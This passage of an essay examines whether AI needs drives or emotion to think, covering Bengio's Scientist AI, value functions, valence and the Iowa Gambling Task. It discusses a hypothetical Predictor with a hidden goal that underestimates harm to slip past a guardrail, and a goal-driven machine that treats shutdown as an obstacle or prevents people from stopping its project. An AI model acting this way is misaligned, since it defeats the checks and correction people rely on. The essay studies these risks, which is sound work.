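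The first step in building the Scientist AI is to label its training data. Ordinary language models learn from sentences that are not marked as true or false. In Bengio's design, a program would rewrite each item either as a fact or as something that somebody said. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements would count as facts. Nearly everything else would become a record of who said what, where and when. For example, the system would learn that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, rather than learning the claim itself as a fact.

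The system must then work out how likely each claim is to be true. Whenever the data record someone making a claim, the system must consider, as one possible explanation, that the person made it because it is true. This is meant to stop the system from learning only what people tend to say. A single fact, such as that a certain chemical is poisonous, can explain thousands of remarks by doctors, manufacturers and novelists. Bengio and colleagues expect a learning system to favour such compact explanations.

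The probabilities should be as close as possible to a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability a hypothesis deserves given the evidence and how likely it seemed beforehand. To calculate it, one multiplies the earlier probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then scales the results so they add up to 100%. In symbols, P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / P(D), where h is the hypothesis and D is the data.

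Suppose 20% of new glues hold under water, and a manufacturer's brochure claims that its new glue does. Makers print this claim for 80% of the glues that hold and 30% of those that don't. Then 16% of all new glues hold and have the claim in their brochure (80% of 20%), and 24% have the claim but don't hold (30% of 80%). Of every 40 glues with the claim, 16 hold, so the posterior probability that this one does is 40%. A system that had stored the claim as a fact would have been certain that the glue held.

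In the Scientist AI, the hypotheses are programs that describe how the world works, and shorter programs start with higher probabilities. Nobody could calculate the exact posterior over all of them, so developers would train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate it. The Predictor takes a question and some background and returns a probability. Its training error would reach zero only if every answer matched the posterior.

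A second component, the Explainer, supplies ideas. Asked whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might suggest a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each step is to be correct. Asked whether tomorrow's ferry will be cancelled, the Explainer might suggest that wind matters. If the Predictor puts the chance of strong wind at 30%, and the chance of cancellation at 90% in strong wind and 10% otherwise, the overall chance of cancellation is 34%. In practice the system would average over several sets of suggestions because it could never consider them all.

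Fornasiere and colleagues describe this arrangement as a generator whose ideas are judged by a neutral estimator, and believe it allows creative thought without making the system dangerous. The generator can produce wild ideas because the estimator has no goal that depends on whether any of them succeeds. But Bengio and colleagues also write that any agency needed for creative thought belongs in separate code around the Predictor, which people can inspect. They therefore claim only that the part that judges what is true needs no agency.

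### What the safety argument proves

The Predictor's answers can change the world even if it has no goals. If a trusted system predicts that a bank has a 90% chance of failing, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. A prediction of 2% may keep them calm, which helps the bank survive. A system that learned from the results of its own published predictions could be rewarded for causing whichever outcome was easier to predict.

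Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of learning. The Predictor would train on a fixed dataset, and training could not reward or penalise it for what happens after someone uses its answers. They call this property consequence invariance. The Predictor could still estimate what an announcement would do to the bank, but the surrounding code would choose between the two self-fulfilling forecasts, using rules that people had written and checked.

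Their example is a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor announces the chance of a step to the right, and any chance it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. A Predictor that secretly wanted to bring the counter to 5 could announce 75% whenever the counter was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. But left and right are otherwise alike, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat them as mirror images. If it pushes right at position 3, it must push left just as hard at position -3, which moves the counter away from 5. The protection is incomplete, because a Predictor could still push the counter towards 0 from both sides without breaking the symmetry.

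The whole system also has a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, and it withholds the answer if the rise exceeds a set limit. For example, if the harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance without the answer and a 1 in 100 chance with it, answering raises the chance tenfold.

A dangerous Predictor would therefore have to underestimate the harm consistently, and often many times over, to get its answers past the guardrail. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by their training error. For each level of error, they consider what share of the Predictors would be dangerous before training has favoured any of them, and by what factor training could increase that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is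 at most the largest such share multiplied by the largest such factor.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if at most one in a billion Predictors is dangerous at any level of error, and training makes the dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of training a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The argument depends on both the initial share and the increase from training being small, which Bengio and colleagues give reasons for but don't prove. They think the share is tiny because random errors would almost never combine to permit a complicated harm, and that training won't increase it much because training contains no signal that points towards the harm.

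The first of these reasons depends on the errors being unrelated. Suppose a Predictor has wrongly learned that a certain kind of computer network is always isolated from the outside world. That one mistake could lower its estimate of harm in thousands of answers at once. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest but uncoordinated mistakes, and they give separate reasons why a hidden goal inside the Predictor would either appear in its explanations or make it less accurate. Experiments would still have to measure how often a single cause can produce many dangerous errors.

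The argument also assumes that the starting probabilities are neutral, that nobody chose the data to steer the system, and that the data contain enough information to recognise the danger. The Predictor must interpret questions as people intend them. The theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, groups of Predictors that interact, or larger agents that use a Predictor as one component.

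The Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. Bengio and colleagues describe what the program that labels the data must achieve, but don't give a finished method. They say the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, although they suggest experiments with converted models as a partial test. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) only proposes tests of the plan's assumptions. LawZero has published an experiment on whether existing language models can detect interference with their internal activity, but its research summaries don't report a trained Predictor. Until someone trains one, nobody can say whether it would be good at science.

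### Who asks the questions?

The woman on the bench could presumably have walked home, but somebody had to tell her to. Somebody would likewise have to tell a research machine without drives what to investigate, and that person might be doing much of the creative work.

This objection is more serious the more the prompter has to contribute. The staff who looked after the salesman had to get him started and keep him going, but telling him to "carry on" added no creative ideas. A few lines of code could send a machine the same message every second for a year. Such code has a drive only in the minimal sense that a robot vacuum cleaner does, and people can read it and switch it off.

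People could also choose the main topic. A laboratory could ask a machine why a certain alloy cracks in the cold, as it might ask a new employee. Researchers often work on problems others have set, and their solutions may still be original. In Drexler's scheme, machines would draw up alternative plans, people would choose between them, and other machines would carry out limited parts of the chosen plan.

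The smaller questions that come up during the work are harder for this view to explain. Someone investigating the alloy has to notice that all the cracks begin near a weld, wonder why, and think of a way to find out. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that solving problems requires the ability to identify and start on such sub-goals, so agency is central to how AI systems can become more intelligent. It adds that the advantages of agency drove the development of intelligence in nature. Drexler could accept this history and still deny that a machine has to repeat it. The point about sub-goals is harder to answer, because a person who had to supply every sub-goal would be doing most of the research.

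The evidence from athymhormic patients is inconclusive. Most of the tests they pass are short tasks with a clear end, and none of the reports describes a patient who carried out a long investigation after one initial prompt. The professor went back to some of his teaching, but Habib mentions no new research.

Bengio's answer is to assign the asking and the judging to different parts of the system. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he compares the Predictor to an idealised theoretical scientist who tries to understand the data and doesn't plan experiments. The surrounding code could plan them instead. For example, it could use the Predictor to estimate which of fifty possible experiments on the alloy would reveal the most, have people or machines carry out that one, and then repeat the process. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a system may be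 an agent even if its Predictor is not, and their theorem doesn't show that the whole system would be safe.

If this worked, the drive to investigate would be in a part of the system that people could inspect, and the part that understands the alloy would have no drive of its own. This claim is narrower than Smigrodzki's but more plausible. The code would still need more than a timer, because choosing one experiment out of fifty requires some way of ranking them. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection.

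## The view that thinking needs valuation but not feeling

Smigrodzki proposed a useful AI without drives and asked Eliezer Yudkowsky's opinion. Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied that such a machine would be bad at thinking. He thought a machine needs utilities, not feelings, to decide what to think about, where to use its computing power and how valuable a piece of information is. Utilities are numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be.

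For example, a machine investigating cracks in an alloy could study the welds, the temperature at which the cracks appear, or the history of the foundry that supplied the metal. It would learn something true from any of these, so a concern for accuracy gives it no reason to start with one rather than another. It can't study everything, because its computing power is limited.

### Habits of thought

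Athymhormic patients look like a counterexample, since many of them reason well when someone questions them. Yudkowsky accepted this and concluded that conscious desires probably play little or no part in how most healthy people think either, and that they steer their thoughts by instinct, much as an experienced driver changes gear.

He had been working deliberately to improve his reasoning, and he then wondered whether athymhormia would make him lose the wish to do so, along with every technique he still had to apply on purpose. He might keep the techniques he had learned more than a year earlier, because they had become automatic. In that case he would seem only slightly less intelligent, about as clever as he had been in 2004.

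This is a conjecture about one imagined patient, but it makes a useful distinction. A person may need drives to get better at thinking, but much less to use the skills he already has. A short test with an examiner measures only how well he uses those skills.

Yudkowsky argued that a person can lose interest in food and still think clearly because of how the brain evolved. He described the brain as a "grab-bag of ad-hoc mechanisms", with one goal system for eating and another for thinking, so damage can disable one and spare the other. In a well-designed AI, he argued, a single mechanism would do both jobs. He predicted that an AI that could become athymhormic would think less efficiently than its rivals and fall behind them. If it succeeded anyway, he expected the weakness to disappear from its design over time.

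The prediction rests on his 2005 statement that he did not know how to build an efficient probability estimator for the real world without a system of utilities to allocate its resources. That statement does not prove that it can't be done. A weather forecasting program estimates the chance of rain well enough without selecting its own calculations, because meteorologists have already chosen them. They can do so in advance because the question is the same every day, whereas research questions change as the work goes on.

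His explanation of the patients also weakens his prediction. If evolution could keep the goal system for thinking apart from the one for eating and still produce good thinkers, engineers might do the same on purpose. Bengio's Scientist AI is one attempt to do this, by separating judging what is true from choosing what to do.

### What a test is worth

Yudkowsky gave no numbers, but an invented example illustrates his point about the value of information. Suppose a laboratory wants a coating that stops the alloy from cracking, and a coating that works would be worth 100. Approach A has a 50% chance of working, and approach B has an independent 40% chance. The laboratory can pursue only one. A is the better choice, with an expected value of 50.

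Now suppose a test costing 5 would show for certain whether A works. Half the time A works, and the laboratory pursues it and gets 100. Otherwise it switches to B, which yields 40 on average. The average of 100 and 40 is 70, so the laboratory can expect 65 after paying for the test.

| Plan | Chance of a working coating | Expected yield after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue B | 40% | 40 |
| Pursue A | 50% | 50 |
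| Test A, then pursue A if it works and B if not | 70% | 65 |
| Test both, then pursue one that works | 70% | 60 |

Testing B as well wastes money because the result can't improve the choice. If A works, the laboratory will pursue A anyway, and if A fails, B is the only approach left.

The test of A is worth running only if a working coating is valuable enough. If its value is W, the expected yield is 0.5W without the test and 0.7W − 5 with it, so testing gives a higher expected yield only when W is more than 25. If W were 10, testing first would reduce the expected yield from 5 to 2. If W were 0, the test would lose 5.

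The probabilities are the same in all these cases, so they can't determine whether to run the test. A system that knew every probability but valued no result would have no reason to run it, or to do anything else. This part of Yudkowsky's argument is hard to dispute.

### Where the value could come from

Someone who favours a machine without drives can reply that the machine doesn't have to supply the 100 itself. The laboratory can state the coating's value along with the question, and the machine can do the arithmetic as a pocket calculator would.

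This reply is largely successful. It even helps with the worry that a person would have to supply every sub-goal. Nobody had to tell the machine to pay up to 20 for the test, because that limit follows from the value of the coating and the chances of success. The machine could calculate the value of calibrating the testing equipment in the same way. Once the laboratory has its coating, the machine does not need to keep valuing coatings.

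But most of what Yudkowsky said holds even if this reply is right. The machine still ranks its options by value, although the value came from outside. The arrangement also works only if people can say beforehand what would count as a good result. A chemist looking for a strong glue might make a weak one that peels off cleanly. It would score zero on her original scale, and somebody would have to see that it might be useful for something else.

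Another reply is that a machine could choose whichever observation gives it the most information, without anyone assigning a value to the result. Information is usually measured in bits, and learning how a fair coin landed gives one bit. The test of A also gives one bit, because its two outcomes are equally likely, so the machine would run it. It would then test B too, which would give about 0.97 bits, although the laboratory has no use for the answer.

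Judged by information gain alone, the test of A would rate no higher than observing a coin toss. Someone would have to specify what the information must be about and how many bits justify an hour of computing. With those instructions, information gain could be a good guide in basic research, where nobody knows what a discovery will be worth. A machine using it needs no practical aims, but it still needs valuation, because it ranks informative observations above uninformative ones.

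Both replies face a practical difficulty because working out the value of a test also uses computing power. If a machine first had to calculate whether that work was worthwhile, it would have to do the same for the new calculation, and it would never begin. At some point it has to use a quick estimate that has worked well enough in the past.

### How a value function works

A value function gives a machine such an estimate. Consider a program that searches for mathematical proofs and receives a reward of 1 when it completes one and 0 at every other step. For each position s that it reaches in a proof, the value function gives a number V(s), its estimate of how well things will turn out from there. After the next step the program is in a new position, s′, and can compare the old estimate with a better-informed one. The difference between them is the temporal-difference error:

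δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step just taken, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less than immediate ones. The error δ is positive if things are going better than expected and negative if worse.

Suppose the program has started a proof by induction and gives its position a value of 0.60, with γ set at 0.9. It works out the next step and finds that an inequality it needs points the wrong way. The new position has a value of 0.10, and there has been no reward. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.51.

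If the program gives an untried proof by contradiction a value of 0.30, it can now drop the induction and try that instead. It can also learn for later proofs by moving its old estimate part of the way towards the new one. If it corrects a tenth of the error, the value of the earlier position falls from 0.60 to about 0.55. After many similar failures, that value falls much further, and so do the values of the positions that led to it, because each estimate depends on the one after it. Eventually the program can avoid such inductions from the start.

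It learned all this without finishing the failed proof. Sutskever explained to Patel that the alternative is to let a system take thousands of steps, grade its final answer, and use that one grade to adjust every step. He believes developers trained some well-known reasoning models this way. A system that learns only from final grades learns nothing from a long task until it produces an answer, and a grade of zero doesn't show where it went wrong.

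A value function can be wrong. Even if the estimate of 0.10 is accurate, at least one in ten such inductions would have led to a proof, and the program abandons those too. Patel raised a more basic difficulty, which he attributed to a paper by the AI company DeepSeek. There are so many possible sequences of steps that it may be hard to learn the value of an unfinished one, especially in programming, where people often have a wrong idea, go back and change something. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning", and that he fully expected developers to use value functions in future if they weren't already.

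The whole procedure consists of adding, multiplying and comparing numbers. Nothing in it requires the program to feel disappointed when the error is negative.

### Sutskever's patient

Sutskever brought up value functions in November 2025 because of a patient he had once read about. A stroke or an accident had destroyed the man's emotional processing. He remained articulate, could solve little puzzles and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever was speaking from memory and did not name the patient. The story sounds like a version of Elliot's, although Elliot had a tumour and kept some of his emotions.

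Patel asked what corresponds to emotion in machine learning. Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing", but that no analogy was very good because value functions did not play a prominent role at the time. He later said, more carefully, that the case might suggest that emotions adjust people's value function in some important way that evolution built in. On this view, emotion is separate from the value function, and a machine could have a value function without anything like emotion to adjust it.

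He thinks emotions work as well as they do because they are simple. People inherited most of them from earlier mammals, and a simple guide can be useful in many situations, including ones our ancestors never met. But it can also go wrong, as when hunger, if it counts as an emotion, guides how much people eat where food is plentiful.

Sutskever also used the value function to explain why people learn so quickly. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone grading every turn, because she can tell immediately how badly she is driving. Sutskever considers this sense very robust in people, with some exceptions related to addiction. He did not explain how to build anything equally robust into a machine. When Patel pressed him on how people manage it, he said he had opinions but could not discuss them freely.

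In the same interview he conceded that anything a system can do with a value function, it can also do without one, "just more slowly". He thought it more fundamental that AI models generalise much worse than people do. If he is right, a value function isn't strictly necessary for thinking, and by his analogy emotion may not be either.

How much this concedes depends on the size of the slowdown. Suppose a proof has twenty steps, with ten options at each step and only one of them right. A program that tried sequences blindly and could check only finished proofs would have 10²⁰ possibilities to test, which would take about three million years at a million a second. A program with a perfect value function would recognise each wrong step at once and need at most 200 tries. Real systems are far from both extremes, because they carry over what they learn from one problem to the next and their value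 functions make mistakes. Even so, the slowdown can be large enough to make a problem unsolvable in practice.

The program without a value function also has to recognise a finished proof. Sutskever's concession is therefore about judging progress along the way. It doesn't show that a system could learn without any valuation, because someone or something still has to grade the answer in the kind of training he described.

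The patient fits this account only partly. If emotion just saves time, a man without it should decide slowly but choose well. This man took hours to choose his socks, but he also managed his money badly, possibly because ordinary life gives people too few attempts to learn from. A program can fail at a million proofs and learn from the grades, but a man who puts all his savings into a bad business can't keep trying. Sutskever asked what the case implied about the role of emotion, without claiming that it proved anything. He said a model might or might not be able to learn the equivalent from its training text.

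### A signal that keeps or discards each thought

Sutskever's analogy leaves open what a value function would do in a brain from moment to moment. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's algorithms might work, argues in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023) that the brain gives every thought a score, which he calls its valence.

Suppose someone thinks, "I could open the window." If the thought's valence is positive, it stays and grows stronger, and may lead to further thoughts or to her getting up and opening the window. If its valence is negative, the brain discards it and picks another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to the way some bacteria find food. They keep swimming in the same direction while things are going well, and otherwise turn at random and set off again. He guesses that valence in humans descends directly from a similar signal in worm-like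 ancestors that lived 600 million years ago.

In reinforcement learning terms, valence is a mixture of a reward and a value function. It can come from built-in circuits, as a reward does, and these make pain count as bad and eating when hungry count as good. It can also reflect expected outcomes, as a value function does. For example, the idea of walking to a shop for sweets can have positive valence even if the walk is dull, because the sweets are part of the thought.

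Valence is therefore not the same as pleasure. A person who is cold may go upstairs for a sweater without enjoying the climb. A thought can also have negative valence without being unpleasant. Byrnes's example is someone simplifying an equation who wonders whether to subtract 3 from both sides, sees that it won't help, and looks for other ideas without being upset.

Byrnes's account also suggests how valuation and feeling could be separated in the brain. He thinks the valence signal controls which thoughts survive, and that a copy of it goes to the part of the brain that generates thoughts, where it works like a sensory input, such as sight or hearing. This copy lets people feel and imagine valence. If he is right, a brain that lost only the copy might still sort its thoughts without feeling that any of them were good or bad, and a machine could have the sorting signal without the copy.

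That possibility is an inference from a theory, parts of which are hard to test. Byrnes says it should seem almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone does a thing she dreads, something about it must have motivated her, perhaps only the idea of getting it over with. No patient's behaviour could contradict this claim. The claim that one brain signal has this power over thoughts is easier to test, and Byrnes accepts that people can reasonably dispute whether such a signal exists.

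### Valuation and new ideas

If Byrnes is right, valuation shapes ideas as they form, as well as the choice between finished ones. A new idea usually starts as a fragment, and its valence determines whether it lasts long enough to lead to another thought. Valence also affects which fragments appear at all, because over time the brain stops producing the kinds of thought it keeps rejecting. A mathematician who has spent years rejecting clumsy arguments may think of fewer of them.

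This could help explain Elliot's results. He thought of as many ways to deal with the broken flower pot as other people did, so on this account the signal that keeps or discards thoughts must still have been working, at least while someone was testing him. His trouble with choosing would have to come from something else, or from that signal being too weak to compare options, though strong enough to list them.

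The same mechanism can suppress original ideas, because a brain learns which thoughts are promising from what has worked before, and an unfamiliar idea may resemble past failures. Byrnes hypothesizes that lowering the valence of every thought by a constant amount would produce something much like depression, and raising it would produce something much like mania. A person would discard good ideas along with bad ones in the first case, and pursue nearly everything that came to mind in the second.

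Other writers describe discovery in machines in similar terms. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, divides discovery into producing varied candidates, judging them, and keeping those that succeed. In *AI Daydreaming*, Gwern proposes a program that would run in the background and repeatedly draw pairs of concepts from a language model's memory. One model would look for connections between them, and a second, the critic, would pick out the valuable ones and add them to the memory, where they could lead to further ideas.

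A hypothetical example shows how much the critic matters. Suppose the first model generates 1,000 connections, 20 of them good. A critic that accepts 75% of the good connections and 5% of the rest would keep 15 good ones and 49 bad ones. Nearly a quarter of the remaining connections would be good, compared with 2% before, but the critic would also have rejected five good ones.

The difficult part is getting a critic that can recognise a good idea. Mathematics has very reliable programs for checking whether a proof is valid, but such a program can confirm that 7,919 times 3 is 23,757 without indicating whether the result is worth having. A person or another part of the system has to judge which true statements are interesting. The critic does not have to feel interested to do this, but it does need a standard that applies to ideas nobody has had before, and a few sentences of instructions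 may not be enough to provide one.

### Long tasks and wanting

Some AI safety researchers believe that difficult work requires both valuation and something that looks from the outside like wanting. They count a system as wanting an outcome if it keeps heading for that outcome whatever gets in its way, and they take no position on what, if anything, it feels.

They argue that no initial plan will survive a long task. A person can plan a five-minute job completely before starting, but developing a new kind of engine takes years, and much of what will go wrong is impossible to foresee. To finish, a system must be good at noticing obstacles, getting round them and returning to its original aim instead of switching goals after each setback. These researchers therefore regard the ability to do long tasks and the appearance of wanting as nearly the same thing. They add that a system may pursue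 an outcome its developers didn't intend, and that one skilled at removing obstacles might treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

The best objection is that this definition of wanting covers systems that are easy to redirect. If a driver misses a turning or finds a road closed, her satellite navigation device works out a new route to the same address, so in the behavioural sense it wants to get her there. But if she types in a different address, it directs her to that one just as persistently. A language model that gives good advice on reaching a goal, and revises the advice when something goes wrong, could be just as easy to redirect. The danger comes from wants that people can't change by giving a new instruction, and success at long tasks doesn't show that a system has wants of this kind.

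Critics of the argument add that people could ask a model for the best next step at each stage, and the model would not have to want anything between questions. Whatever keeps asking the questions may turn the whole system into an agent, as with the code around Bengio's Predictor. But that doesn't make the system dangerous if the code pursues goals that people set and stops when they tell it to.

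The objection therefore shows that long research projects don't require a machine to have lasting goals of its own. They do require an aim that stays fixed for the length of the project, which is more than a single valuation but less than a drive. It is harder to tell whether such an aim would stay easy to change in a research machine than in a navigation device. The navigation device has a map of the roads but no model of the driver, so it can't predict that she might change the address, let alone prevent it. A machine that understood its laboratory could predict that people might stop the project, and it would have a reason to prevent them if it valued finishing the project above everything else, but not if it valued doing whatever the laboratory currently asked.

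## What the damage took away and what it left

Damasio attributes Elliot's bad decisions to his loss of emotion, which left him without the bodily warnings that would have put him off bad options. But Elliot might have decided just as badly with his emotions intact if he had lost only the ability to compare options. The difference matters for building a machine because a programmer can easily give it numbers to compare, but nobody knows how to give it feelings.

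Elliot did well on nearly every test, so his results couldn't settle this. Damasio's group at the University of Iowa needed a test he would fail.

### A game that Elliot kept losing

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game now called the Iowa Gambling Task. A player receives $2,000 in play money and chooses cards from four decks, lettered A to D. Every card wins some money, and some also carry a penalty. The player tries to finish with as much money as possible, but nobody tells her how the decks differ or that the game will stop after 100 cards.

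| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalty | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | $1,250 | $250 lost |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | $1,250 | $250 lost |
| C | $50 | Five, of $25 to $75 | $250 | $250 gained |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | $250 | $250 gained |

Decks A and B pay more per card, but after penalties the player loses an average of $25 a card, which would use up the loan in 80 cards. Players can't calculate this exactly during the game. Bechara and colleagues asked some healthy people with superior memory and intelligence to keep track of the penalties aloud, and even they couldn't give the net result for each deck. Players have to rely on a rough impression, as people do when they choose a business partner.

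Bechara and colleagues gave the game to 44 healthy people, to Elliot and six similar patients, and to nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, then moved to C and D. Elliot and the similar patients began the same way but kept going back to A and B. The nine people with other injuries played like the healthy group, so brain damage in general could not explain the result. Elliot played three more times over the following months and got no better, although healthy players improved with practice.

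The researchers chose the seven patients because they had both ventromedial damage and a record of bad decisions. Someone with the same injury who made sensible decisions would not have qualified, so the study doesn't show how often such damage leads to bad decisions.

Healthy people don't always play well either. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) cites a review in which 13 of 17 studies found that players chose B, a bad deck, as often as D, a good one. In *Neural Correlates of Successful and Unsuccessful Strategical Mechanisms Involved in Uncertain Decision-Making* (Giustiniani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2015), 20 healthy people played 200 cards each. Nine found a good strategy, and eleven never settled on one. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that a particular person has lost an ability.

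Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were short-sighted, and that whatever was about to happen guided their choices. The researchers rejected the simple explanation that the patients cared too much about winning or too little about losing. In an unpublished version of the game, where the penalties came at once and the rewards later, the penalties influenced the patients more than the rewards did. In the ordinary game, too, the patients avoided a deck for a while after a big loss, as healthy players do, but they went back to it sooner.

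Tiago Maia and James McClelland pointed out a flaw in this conclusion ten years later. Each penalty comes on the same card as the win, so no loss is delayed. The next card from deck B loses $25 on average, while the next card from deck D gains $25. Even a player who cared only about the next card should prefer D.

Bechara and colleagues also suggested two reasons why the patients might ignore the future. Perhaps they could not keep the likely outcomes in mind long enough to reason about them, or perhaps they could picture the outcomes but nothing marked them as good or bad. Damasio's theory predicts the second, and the researchers tested for it by measuring the players' skin conductance.

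### Sweating before a risky card

A person who is tense or excited sweats slightly more, and damp skin conducts electricity better. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) measured skin conductance while healthy people and patients played the game. The experimenters stopped play after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask the players what they knew.

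By about card 50, all ten healthy players suspected that A and B were riskier, according to The Seattle Times' *Study* (1997). By card 80, seven of them knew how to win. The other three never worked it out but still made good choices. The healthy players had begun to sweat when they considered taking a card from A or B, apparently before they could say what was wrong with those decks.

The patients showed no such response before choosing. Several worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them. Bechara and colleagues concluded that an unconscious bias normally steers people towards good choices before they know why, and that without it even accurate knowledge may not be enough to make them choose well.

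Latibeaudiere and colleagues report that people with ventromedial damage still had skin responses to wins and losses after they happened. People with amygdala damage responded to neither, and they also played badly. The ventromedial patients therefore still reacted to losing $1,250 but no longer had the warning response beforehand. Skin responses don't show what anyone felt, but these results make "loss of emotion" too broad a description of the ventromedial patients' condition.

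### What the players already knew

The 1997 experiment depended on players' answers to two vague questions: what they knew about what was going on in the game, and how they felt about it. Although the researchers asked for everything a player knew, he might have kept a half-formed suspicion to himself or given a short answer to get on with the game.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, tested this with 40 students. They asked 20 of them the original questions and the other 20 more detailed ones. The second group rated each deck, said what net result they expected from it, and estimated how much it paid, how many cards in ten carried a loss, and the average loss. The researchers could use these estimates to calculate the net result a student should expect. For example, a student who said that deck B paid $100, with one loss in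 ten of about $1,250, should expect to lose $25 a card (100 − 1/10 × 1,250 = −25).

The original questions gave much the same result as in 1997, with students choosing well while they seemed to have only a hunch. But the detailed questions showed that at every stop, starting after 20 cards, most students could already identify a deck that had served them well. More students knew a good deck than chose one. Nearly all those who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. One student's figures did not support her choices, but her comments about the decks did.

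Maia and McClelland showed that the students' knowledge was good enough to explain their choices without assuming an unconscious bias. They acknowledged that this doesn't prove the students used that knowledge, and that an unconscious bias might also have influenced the choices.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the theory had never depended on players not knowing which decks were bad. They argued that a gut feeling can help someone who already knows the facts, and that the main evidence came from patients with largely intact intellect but impaired emotional reactions. They also asked why patients who knew about the bad decks didn't sweat, if that knowledge causes the sweating.

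The reply is fair as a statement of Damasio's theory, which allows for both conscious and unconscious markers, but it gives up much of what made the 1997 result striking. Maia and McClelland (2005) at first scored each student by what that student had experienced so far, because decks A and B do pay better early on. When they rescored their data using the 1997 definition of a good deck, at least 80% of the students knew by card 50 that C and D were the good decks. They added that the 1997 data gave no statistically significant evidence of more sweating over A and B before that point.

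In the patients who knew but didn't sweat, a single injury might have cut both the route from knowledge to action and the route from knowledge to the sweat glands.

Even in healthy people, it isn't clear that the sweating marks a deck as bad. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable results. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks had the more variable results. Players sweated more before taking cards from the good decks, and they chose those decks more often. Damasio's group suggested that this sweating reflected a pleasant expectation. That is possible, but if sweating can accompany both good and bad expectations, the brain needs some other signal to distinguish them.

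*Sweating the Small Stuff* (Simonovic and colleagues, 2019) pooled the skin studies and found a modest link between sweating before a choice and playing well. This suggests that the 1997 result was not a fluke, but it does not show whether sweating helps people to choose or people sweat because they have recognised a risky deck.

### An early habit to unlearn

The first nine cards in Deck B each win $100 with no penalty, so a player who keeps choosing the deck is $900 ahead before the tenth card takes away $1,250. A player has to learn to like the deck and then learn to stop choosing it. Maia and McClelland suggested that the patients could do only the first.

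Psychologists call this kind of change reversal learning. In an early study by Rolls and colleagues, which Maia and McClelland describe, people saw one of two patterns at a time on a touch screen. They gained a point for touching one pattern or leaving the other alone, and lost a point for doing the opposite. Once people had learned this, the experimenters switched which pattern they should touch. Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could say that the rule had changed but kept touching the old pattern. The patients who did worst on the task also had the most trouble in everyday life.

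In *Different underlying impairments in decision-making following ventromedial and dorsolateral frontal lobe damage in humans* (2005), Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested whether the same weakness explained the gambling results. They kept the same cards in each deck but changed their order, so that A and B no longer looked better at the start. On this version, the patients with ventromedial damage did about as well overall as healthy people.

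This result is the hardest to reconcile with Damasio's account. If the patients lacked a signal that marks bad decks as bad, they should have lost the reordered game too. But they evidently could form a preference for the good decks when they had no earlier preference to overcome.

Bechara and colleagues replied that a player needs some signal to abandon a deck that used to pay, and they argued that this signal is itself emotional. They also pointed out that many ventromedial patients, including Elliot, cope very well with the rule changes in the Wisconsin card-sorting test.

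Maia and McClelland replied that the card-sorting test and reversal learning require different kinds of change. In the card-sorting test, a person has to stop sorting by colour, say, and start sorting by shape, which depends on the lateral prefrontal cortex. In reversal learning, a choice that used to be rewarded is now penalised, and adjusting to that depends on the ventromedial cortex. They also doubted that the stop signal passes through the body. The ventromedial cortex connects directly to part of the striatum, a region of the basal ganglia involved in choosing actions, and damage to that part also impairs reversal learning. A signal routed through the body would be slower and less precise.

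Even if Bechara and colleagues are right about the stop signal, it does much less than Damasio's theory requires. He proposed markers that narrow 1,000 possible futures to a few. A signal that only helps people give up an option they used to prefer would still be useful, but someone without it could think well about an unfamiliar problem.

Unlearning doesn't explain everything either. Bechara and colleagues cite an analysis in which Julie Stout used a mathematical model to separate the influence of recent cards from that of older ones. She found that the patients relied more on the latest result than on the whole history. Deck B looks excellent to someone who has just won $100 from it and gives little weight to an earlier loss of $1,250. Such a player has trouble combining many results into a single estimate, which is a problem of valuation.

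In *Differential effects of insular and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions on risky decision-making*, Clark, Bechara and colleagues told people the odds before each bet, so they had nothing to learn or unlearn. Patients with ventromedial damage still bet more than other people, whether the odds were good or poor, which suggests that they lacked some ordinary caution. Damasio could reasonably cite this as support, though it doesn't show whether healthy people's caution comes from a bodily warning.

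### Choosing well without much bodily feedback

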